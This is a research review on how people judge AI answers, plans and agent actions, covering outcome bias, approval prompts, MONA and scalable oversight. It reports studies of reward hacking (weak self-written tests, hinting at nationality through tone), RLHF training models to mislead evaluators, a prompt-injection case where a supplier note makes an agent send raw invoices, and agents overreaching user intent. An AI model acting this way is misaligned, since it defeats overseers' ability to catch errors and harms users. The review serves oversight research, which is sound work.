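| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Every average became less favorable to the chatbot, but only the change in trust was statistically significant, and a p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence when there are five tests. The changes may also come from very few people. The p-value for clarity was 0.068, but it would be tiny if 29 independent ratings had fallen and none had risen. The test would give 0.068 if the researchers compared each person's averages, and four people's averages fell while nobody's rose.

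The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another read several papers after a conversation about a school project and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. Both changed their minds because they had learned something in the meantime. But one participant said that the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the AI agreed with her, so being asked so often may have lowered some ratings by itself. Researchers could measure this effect with a comparison group that rated old conversations again when no related event had happened since.

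A much larger randomised trial, with 2,302 people, measured what happened after people received advice instead of asking them to rate it again. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported it in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Among those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

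The fact that someone followed advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice helped. But well-being is a crude measure, and good advice about a job application might not make anyone happier within two weeks. For many kinds of advice, nobody has yet compared people's judgments of the advice with its results. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, leaves to future research whether those judgments predict how people's decisions turn out.

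### Outcome bias

One problem with waiting for the outcome is that people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was a matter of luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students judge medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. In other versions the patient made the decision himself. Students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct).

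Many students remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one version.

| | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician decided, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient decided, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
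| Physician decided, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient decided, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Most people in the newer study thought evaluators should consider the outcome, so many of them were applying a standard they believed in. But even the 44 people who thought outcomes shouldn't count gave an average of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence when the decision-maker may have known something the judge doesn't. This explains why hindsight works well in the shop example. The chatbot could see the product list and the customer couldn't, so the customer learns that the claim was false when the television turns out not to have 8K. In the bypass example, everyone knew the 8% risk, so the man's death reveals nothing new about the decision. Before using hindsight feedback, a developer should ask whether a bad outcome would show a fault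 in the answer or only bad luck.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome can also make it seem more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. An evaluator may then blame an answer for missing something that nobody could have foreseen.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. Students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and used it to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were first told which outcome had occurred, and for most of them this information was false. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all the passages, an outcome seemed 10.8 percentage points more likely to people who had been told it happened.

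The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a scale from 1 to 7, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on average, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, a short warning in a chatbot's answer could look minor until what it warned about happens.

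Fischhoff then told other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely, so telling people to ignore what happened is unlikely to stop it from affecting their ratings. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025. The successful one had 890 participants, who also had to ignore the outcome. The evidence for this experiment is therefore more mixed than the evidence for the bypass case.

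A more reliable precaution is to have evaluators record a verdict before they learn the outcome. Afterwards, they can judge whether the advice was sound given what the AI could have known and, separately, whether it worked. Knowing the outcome can't bias the first verdict, though it will still bias the later answers.

### Good advice with a bad result

Suppose a traveler can book a nonrefundable hotel room for $200 or a refundable one for $240. There is a 5% chance that she will have to cancel. A chatbot tells her to take the cheaper room. If 100 travelers follow this advice, 95 of them save $40 each and five lose $200 each. Together they are $2,800 better off, so the advice is good.

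This traveler falls ill and loses her $200. If she rates the answer after that, she will probably give it a low score and prefer another chatbot that recommended the refundable room. Training a model on her rating alone would push it toward the wrong advice. Over many ratings the harm is small, because 95% of travelers would prefer the first chatbot's advice in hindsight.

Averaging doesn't help when the rare outcome is very bad. If the prices were $2,000 and $2,040, 95 travelers would still save $40 each, but the other five would lose $2,000 each, so the advice would cost an average of $62 per person. In hindsight, 95% of travelers would still prefer it, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which only counts wins, would give it the same lead of about 2.9 points as before. Hindsight comparisons based on one outcome at a time can therefore reward a chatbot for taking small, frequent gains at the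 risk of a rare, large loss. Showing evaluators what happened to all 100 travelers would avoid this.

In a long plan, it is even harder to tell a bad decision from bad luck, because later steps can improve or spoil the result of an earlier one.

### When the simulation is wrong

A simulator can easily produce those 100 outcomes, but some of them will be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes are less dangerous than the customer's, because the chatbot can't cause them by what it says. To test a worse simulator, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the small chatbot's own underlying model. With reinforcement learning, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still far better than −0.71.

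However, the shop is an easy test because the simulator mostly had to determine whether a product had a certain feature. Consistent mistakes by a simulator would do more harm in other settings. If a simulator wrongly assumes that a herbal remedy cures migraines, evaluators will see simulated patients recover, and training will reward the chatbot for recommending the remedy, even if the chatbot deceives no one.

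Even an accurate view of the outcome can leave out important information. In another case from the shop, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 one did, and she bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the outcome didn't reveal that the chatbot's statement was false, although her true utility was only 0.81. Liang and colleagues point out that this kind of feedback can still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. They propose revealing the other products too, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in real life.

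### Outcomes that come too late, and people nobody asked

Using real outcomes avoids the simulator's mistakes, but developers may have to wait for them. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback gets closer to an ideal judgment as the evaluator sees more steps. How quickly this happens depends on the discount factor, γ. If each day counts 10% less than the day before and all days are otherwise equally important, an evaluator who sees the first 50 days misses only 0.5% of the total. If each day counts just 1% less, she misses about 60%. Advice on what to cook tonight is like the first case, and advice on a pension is more like the second.

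In the browser study, 111 of the 182 conversations never got a second rating. The extension asked for one only if the person opened an email that resembled the conversation, so advice that people ignored, or whose results never reached their inbox, would be missing from the second ratings.

Waiting doesn't help if the harm falls on someone other than the person judging the answer. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will get a tenant to leave, and the letter falsely claims that the tenant has no right to stay. The landlord is pleased with the letter at once and even more pleased a month later, when the flat is empty. The utility rule in the shop also leaves out harm to others, since it counts only what happens to the customer.

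Flattering personal advice can also affect other people, though less obviously. Stanford (2026) quotes researcher Myra Cheng, who worries that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, although friction can be good for a relationship. A user who is told he was right in a quarrel with his brother may still be glad of that answer a year later, while his brother is still waiting for an apology. A developer could ask outside evaluators to consider the brother's side, but they would know him only from the user's description.

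## How should people be asked to judge a plan or a long course of action?

An AI agent can spend hours on one task, and people often have to judge its work before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose two agents are clearing duplicates out of a family's photo collection. After ten minutes, agent A has deleted 2,000 duplicates without making a backup. Agent B has deleted none, because it is still making one. An evaluator asked which agent is doing better could pick A, because it has achieved more, or B, because deleting family photos without a backup is reckless. The question doesn't specify whether she should judge progress or caution.

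### Reward so far and distance from the best decision

Reinforcement learning researchers have a formula for each reading. They divide a course of action into steps and give each step a reward, r, a number for how good its immediate result is. The partial return of a path is the sum of its rewards:

partial return = r1 + r2 + … + rn

Regret measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that anyone could still collect from situation s, and Q*(s, a) the total from taking action a in that situation and acting perfectly afterwards. Then

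regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

where Σ means adding up over all the steps. A perfect decision adds nothing to regret.

The two measures can favor different paths. For example, a delivery van on a grid might lose 1 point per move, gain 1 for each coin and gain 50 at the goal. The goal is five squares to the east, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. Each of the three squares to the west has a coin that the van can collect only once. The table compares two paths of three moves.

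| | West, collecting three coins | East, toward the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 3 = 0 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Best total still available | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Partial return plus best total still available | 42 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 42 = 3 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

The western path has the higher partial return, and the eastern path has the lower regret. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 95% of evaluators will choose west if they judge by partial return, but only 5% will if they judge by regret.

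A developer who assumes the wrong reading will misunderstand the verdicts. Suppose evaluators choose east because it is the better decision, but the training method assumes they chose by partial return. Under that assumption, their choice makes sense only if coins have negative value, so the van may learn to avoid them.

Most RLHF methods assume partial return. This assumption hardly matters for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because there is only one step to judge. It matters more for agents that take many steps.

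Another difference is that luck affects partial return but not regret. A lottery winner has a higher partial return than a loser, but their regret is equal because both made the same decision to buy a ticket. Evaluators who judged by regret would therefore not show outcome bias.

### Can developers choose which reading people use?

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that tried to move people toward one reading or the other. After playing a delivery game much like the one above and learning what everything in it was worth, participants compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. The researchers tried three interventions: showing people each path's partial return or regret, teaching them to calculate it, and changing only the question.

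| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | None |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small but significant (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

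Showing the number is only a proof of concept, because a developer who already knew the rewards wouldn't need to ask anyone. Teaching is more practical but hard work for the evaluators. In the test with a second game, people who learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned partial return, which only requires adding up points.

The wording of the question is the easiest thing to change. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret.

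The wording results come from nine people per group. The researchers removed 33 of 60 participants for failing checks of attention or understanding, and stopped at nine because they couldn't find a suitable tenth person for one group. Their significance test compared individual verdicts, up to 450 per group, but verdicts from the same person tend to be alike. One or two people with unusual habits could therefore have produced much of the small effect.

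A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the rewards so far and the van's prospects at the end of the path, but it significantly shifted their judgments toward regret. Developers therefore need to test whether people interpret a new wording as intended.

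Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also estimated the game's rewards from the verdicts and calculated how a van would drive if it maximized them. Showing people the number led to near-perfect driving more often than the neutral version did. Both new questions also did so in the game without tunnels, even though one hadn't significantly changed the verdicts. Teaching people regret helped too, but teaching them partial return made the driving worse when they judged the same game. The researchers attribute this to the partial-return formula, under which quite different rewards can explain the same verdicts. They compared these driving results by eye, without a significance test.

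People may lean toward regret even without training. In the second game, regret fitted untrained people's judgments better than partial return fitted the judgments of people trained to use it. If that holds for real tasks, it may be easier to change the formula than to train the evaluators.

### Approving each step for its future value

An evaluator has to think ahead to judge the photo agent's backup, because a backup achieves nothing by itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method built around such judgments, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

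Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the step with the highest total of present and future rewards. This can teach it schemes that no evaluator foresaw, in which an early step makes it easier to earn rewards later without doing the job. MONA scores each step separately:

score = immediate reward + approval

Approval is the evaluator's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training raises each step's own score and ignores the rewards of later steps, so all the planning comes from the evaluator's foresight.

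On the grid above, moving one square east loses 1 point but raises the best total still available from 45 to 46, so an evaluator with perfect foresight would score the move −1 + 1 = 0. Moving west earns nothing overall, because the coin makes up for the point lost by moving, and it lowers the best total to 44, so its score is 0 − 1 = −1. Each score is the move's regret with a minus sign, so an evaluator using MONA is in effect estimating regret in advance.

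In one experiment, an AI system wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that a bad program could pass them. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests didn't count toward the step of writing them, so easy tests brought no extra reward. The resulting programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

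The method is hard for the evaluator, who has to recognize a useful step without seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to ask. The safest is to ask whether the step would help if the evaluator finished the task herself, but then the agent can learn only plans she could carry out. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful the step will be if the agent continues, since people can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have made.

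The MONA paper advises against basing approval on actual outcomes, which conflicts with hindsight simulation. In another experiment, an AI system summarized loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. When the researchers scored each summary by the decision a fixed model made from it, the system learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. Judging in hindsight can expose a false promise in a single answer, but it can also reward a scheme that nobody noticed. MONA, by contrast, can't correct a single answer that deceives the evaluator.

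With MONA, a system also misses good moves that look bad to the evaluator. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An evaluator would probably have rejected it. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't check.

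The evaluator's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In a simple grid world, the researchers added random errors to the approvals. Even with large errors, the agent could learn the intended behavior, but training had to take more of the later rewards into account, which brings back some of the risk. None of these experiments used approvals from people. Human errors may not be random, since the way someone describes a plan can push everyone's forecast in the same direction.

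### A detailed plan sounds more likely to succeed

If each step of a ten-step plan has a 95% chance of working, and the steps are independent, the whole plan has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). People tend to overestimate such chances. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The single draw was the better bet, with a 50% chance against 48%.

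Added detail can make a story seem more likely, although an extra condition can never make it more probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction error. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion gave a reason for the break, just as a well-written plan gives a reason for each step.

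Listing possibilities separately, which Tversky and Derek Koehler called unpacking, can have the related effect of raising their total estimated probability. In 1994 they asked students about the causes of deaths in the United States. The students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, these added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the separate estimates added up to 53%. Steven Sloman and colleagues later found that naming only unusual examples can lower an estimate instead.

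A developer can therefore make the same plan look better or worse. People asked "How likely is this to fail?" will probably give a lower figure than the total they would give if asked separately about lost files, wrong permissions and other problems. A vivid account of how the plan will succeed could also lower their estimate of failure.

Asking for the probability that each step succeeds and multiplying the answers avoids the conjunction error, but small mistakes compound. If an evaluator says 95% for each of ten steps when the truth is 99%, the product is about 60% instead of 90%. Multiplying the answers also ignores that steps often fail together, for instance when they all rely on the same password. It seems sensible to ask for both the plan's overall chance of success and the chance for each step, and to discuss the plan if they don't match.

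Another approach is the premortem, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which people assume that the plan has already failed and write down why. Before approving the deletions, the owner of the photo collection could read "It is next week and your wedding photos are gone. What happened?" In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. The experiment didn't test whether the lower confidence was more accurate, and a premortem may make someone who already doubts a good plan too pessimistic.

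### Forecasts by year, by probability, by task and by job

Surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues show that the form of a question can change a forecast, even among experts. Some researchers were asked for the probability of an event by a fixed time, as in "How likely is this within 20 years?" Others were asked when it would reach a fixed probability, as in "In how many years will this be 50% likely?" The, second group gave earlier forecasts on the whole.

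Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a far bigger difference. In the 2023 survey, one group forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another group forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

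The wording may not explain the whole 69-year gap. Before answering the question about all occupations, people considered particular jobs and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which probably reminded them of difficult cases. The dates are of little use now because AI has advanced so quickly since 2023, but someone who asks when an agent will finish a project could run into the same problem.

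### When people stop reading the prompts

The simplest question about an agent's next step is whether to approve or deny it. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported a rate of 93%. Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests users approve.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people had got used to clicking "approve". Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and they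 might have read more carefully if their own work had been at risk.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. The paper warns against systems that use past approvals to learn what a user wants to permit, because an approval may reflect only fatigue or a deadline.

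Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Because people don't report the sessions that go well, these reports can't show how risky either practice is.

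Whether users see prompts also depends on the default setting. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had added a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In August, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscriptions, so that an AI classifier now checks each action and blocks risky ones.

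The classifier blocked 89% of the commands the testers had seen. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product. In Anthropic's earlier, less favorable test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that the classifier was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

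### What should an approval prompt show?

Even a careful reader can't judge an action if the prompt leaves out what makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into "report.csv", which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so the prompt gives the user no reason to object.

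The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
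| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw the summary could read, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but they had to decide for themselves whether this broke the rules. Everything in the summary was also in the log. After adjustment, people who saw the summary approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those with the log alone, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. The evidence for showing more information is therefore stronger than the evidence for summarizing it. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and 7 of 30 without it.

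In real use, far fewer than half of requests are dangerous, so people would probably pay less attention than these volunteers did. Few programmers would spend half a minute on each of a hundred prompts a day. A detailed prompt makes more sense for the few actions that are hard to undo.

### Setting rules in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

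One group approved or denied every action. A second group approved or denied only the actions an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven unwanted ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

People who set rules blocked 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those who decided everything and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. The rules themselves did little harm, because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups.

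Yan's data don't show why. People may have felt protected by their own rules. Or the most cautious may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, but that can't explain the lower share of blocked actions overall, which includes actions the rules blocked. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group with rules.

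The group with the AI reviewer got 10 prompts instead of 18 but was no stricter about the unwanted actions. The study took only about 11 minutes, so fewer prompts may help more over a long working day.

### Every step, the whole plan, or somewhere in between

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, but plans and commands also differ in content, so the format may not explain the difference. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) is closer to a direct test. It had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, some approved or corrected each step, some did both, and the rest did neither.

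Neither kind of involvement made people better at telling when to trust the agent. When the plan was flawed, no group judged its reliability correctly in more than 27% of cases. Editing fixed a few attempts at a currency exchange, where the agent had put two transactions into one step, but it also made good plans worse. Three plans that started with a perfect score of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Checking each step clearly helped with only one task, planning a trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who hadn't edited the plan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and today's agents make fewer and different mistakes.

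If users check only at the end, they have to search for any mistake and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will get at least one wrong in 40% of runs. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a formula for choosing the best points to stop and check, based on the time lost to late corrections and the time each check takes. Fewer stops are needed when the agent is more reliable.

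In one study, 48 people supervised simulated agents with planted errors. Checking at points chosen by a formula took 13.5% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study didn't compare this method with checking every step, and the formula assumes that users will recognize a mistake when they reach it.

That assumption is doubtful. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 testers found errors faster, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display. In the researchers' earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed "reasonable". Asking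 which path "reflects better decision-making" could encourage the same mistake, because a sensible-looking process can still contain a wrong step.

Approving a plan also does little good if the agent later departs from it in a way that nobody can see. In the invoice example, the user might have approved a plan that ended with "send the report to the auditor". The dangerous request would have matched that plan exactly. To catch it, someone would have had to check the file's contents just before the agent sent it.

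## Do smaller questions, more time or opposing arguments help evaluators find errors?

The user in the invoice example could have found the problem by opening the file, because anyone can tell raw invoices from a summary. But opening the file doesn't help an evaluator who knows much less than the system. Someone who can't program could read every line of an agent's code and still miss the mistake. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They have tried giving evaluators more time, smaller questions, and arguments for both sides.

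### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of. If people overlook certain mistakes, the model can gain more approval by making its mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens.

They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The training rewards were automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on visitors' choices at Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed a problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or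 three simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had the full text and three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
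| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators hadn't put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

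Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes used irrelevant evidence or became contradictory halfway through. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence in them was more plausible. The model's programs also became harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

The time limits applied only to the people who tested the finished models, so this result doesn't show that hasty verdicts spoil training. The evaluators whose verdicts trained one of the reading models had no time limit. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the limit, so nobody knows how many of the wrong answers people would have caught in an hour. Models misled people far less often when the training reward depended on whether their outputs were actually correct.

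Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with people judging current models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a related study, found that RLHF raised satisfaction ratings but also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. However, a high satisfaction rating doesn't show that anyone believed a false claim.

### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely each of the two possible answers was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

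Researching GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains some true claims, and people may have trusted its conclusion more each time they confirmed one.

Participants who had only GPT-4's answer and the web got 74% of the questions right. They would have got 75% by accepting every answer without checking. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and got 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people research better without an AI's answer, but it suggests that skill at research varies widely.

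Longer checks also leave a developer with fewer verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists this trade-off as an open question. Suppose an evaluator is right 70% of the time after three minutes and 80% of the time after nine. Instead of one person spending nine minutes on an item, three people could spend three minutes each and vote. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), almost as often as the slower evaluator.

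Majority voting makes errors more likely when most evaluators make the same mistake. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading tests, people approved 65% of the wrong answers after the model was trained. If each evaluator independently had a 65% chance of approving any wrong answer, a majority of three would approve about 72% of them. Adding evaluators would then make the developer more confident in the wrong verdict.

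The institute also asks whether people can tell how much time to spend on an item. In theory, they should decide quickly on very easy and very hard items, because more thought is unlikely to change the verdict on either. A fixed time limit for every item therefore wastes time on both kinds.

### One answer, five questions

Another approach is to replace "Is this answer good?" with narrower questions. In 2022, DeepMind asked evaluators to try to make its chatbot Sparrow break one particular rule and then say whether it had. A rubric is a list of such questions, often with points for each. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, OpenAI had physicians write the criteria and decide how many points each was worth.

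Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to preserve green beans in jars. Answer A is clear and complete, but its method is to heat the jars in boiling water, which can fail to kill the bacteria that cause botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning. Answer B correctly uses a pressure canner, which gets hotter, but its steps are out of order and it leaves out storage.

An evaluator who has never preserved food might give A an overall score of 6 out of 7 and B a 4. With a rubric, she would answer five questions instead:

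| Does the answer ... | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| list everything the user needs? | Yes | Yes |
| give the steps in order? | Yes | No |
| tell the user to use a pressure canner? | No | Yes |
| say how to store the jars? | Yes | No |
| use plain language? | Yes | Yes |
| **Score if every item is worth 1 point** | **4 of 5** | **3 of 5** |
| **Score if the canner is worth 5 points** | **4 of 9** | **7 of 9** |

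The evaluator can now find the dangerous mistake without knowing about botulism, because the rubric's writer knew about it when writing the third question. If that question had been "Does the answer say how to heat the jars?", A would have got full marks. Rubrics therefore move much of the work from the evaluator to the writer, who needs to know in advance what could go wrong.

With equal weights, A still wins with 4 out of 5. A safe answer that omits only storage advice would get the same score, so the total doesn't show whether an answer's mistake is inconvenient or could poison someone. B wins once the canner question counts for more than 2 points. But even if it counts for 5, adding four questions about presentation that A passes and B fails would put A ahead again, 8 points to 7. A developer who thinks no dangerous answer should win needs a separate rule that rejects any answer failing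 the safety question.

The weights can also hide disagreement. Two evaluators may give the same five answers even though one cares mostly about safety and the other about clarity. The developer sets the weights, and so decides which priority counts more, without input from either evaluator.

### Do people answer small questions correctly?

Even three simple questions can be hard to answer reliably. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a check of 522 summaries of customer conversations. Human evaluators and an AI judge each said whether a summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. Measured against an expert's verdicts, the AI did better than the humans on almost every measure, even though the human verdicts were majorities over three rounds.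 The study did not compare these questions with asking for an overall score, so the questions may still have helped the human evaluators.

Small questions can also draw people's attention to details that don't help them. In Recchia and colleagues' study, half of the freelancers got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list included looking up the two possible verbs, one meaning "cry" and the other "scream", and checking whether the phrase for "at the funeral" was correct. The verbs are important, but the phrase for "at the funeral" is the same in both translations, so checking it can't help anyone choose between them.

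The group given lists of suggested sub-questions got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the group without them. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested sub-questions were likely to help. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether good sub-questions help, but it shows a risk in letting a system suggest how people should check it.

The style of an answer also influences how people judge its specific faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had people mark errors in outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted people's judgments of factual errors, even though the researchers asked about those errors separately. The researchers also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy and inconsistency. Asking separately about facts clarifies what evaluators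 should judge, but doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize an error stated confidently.

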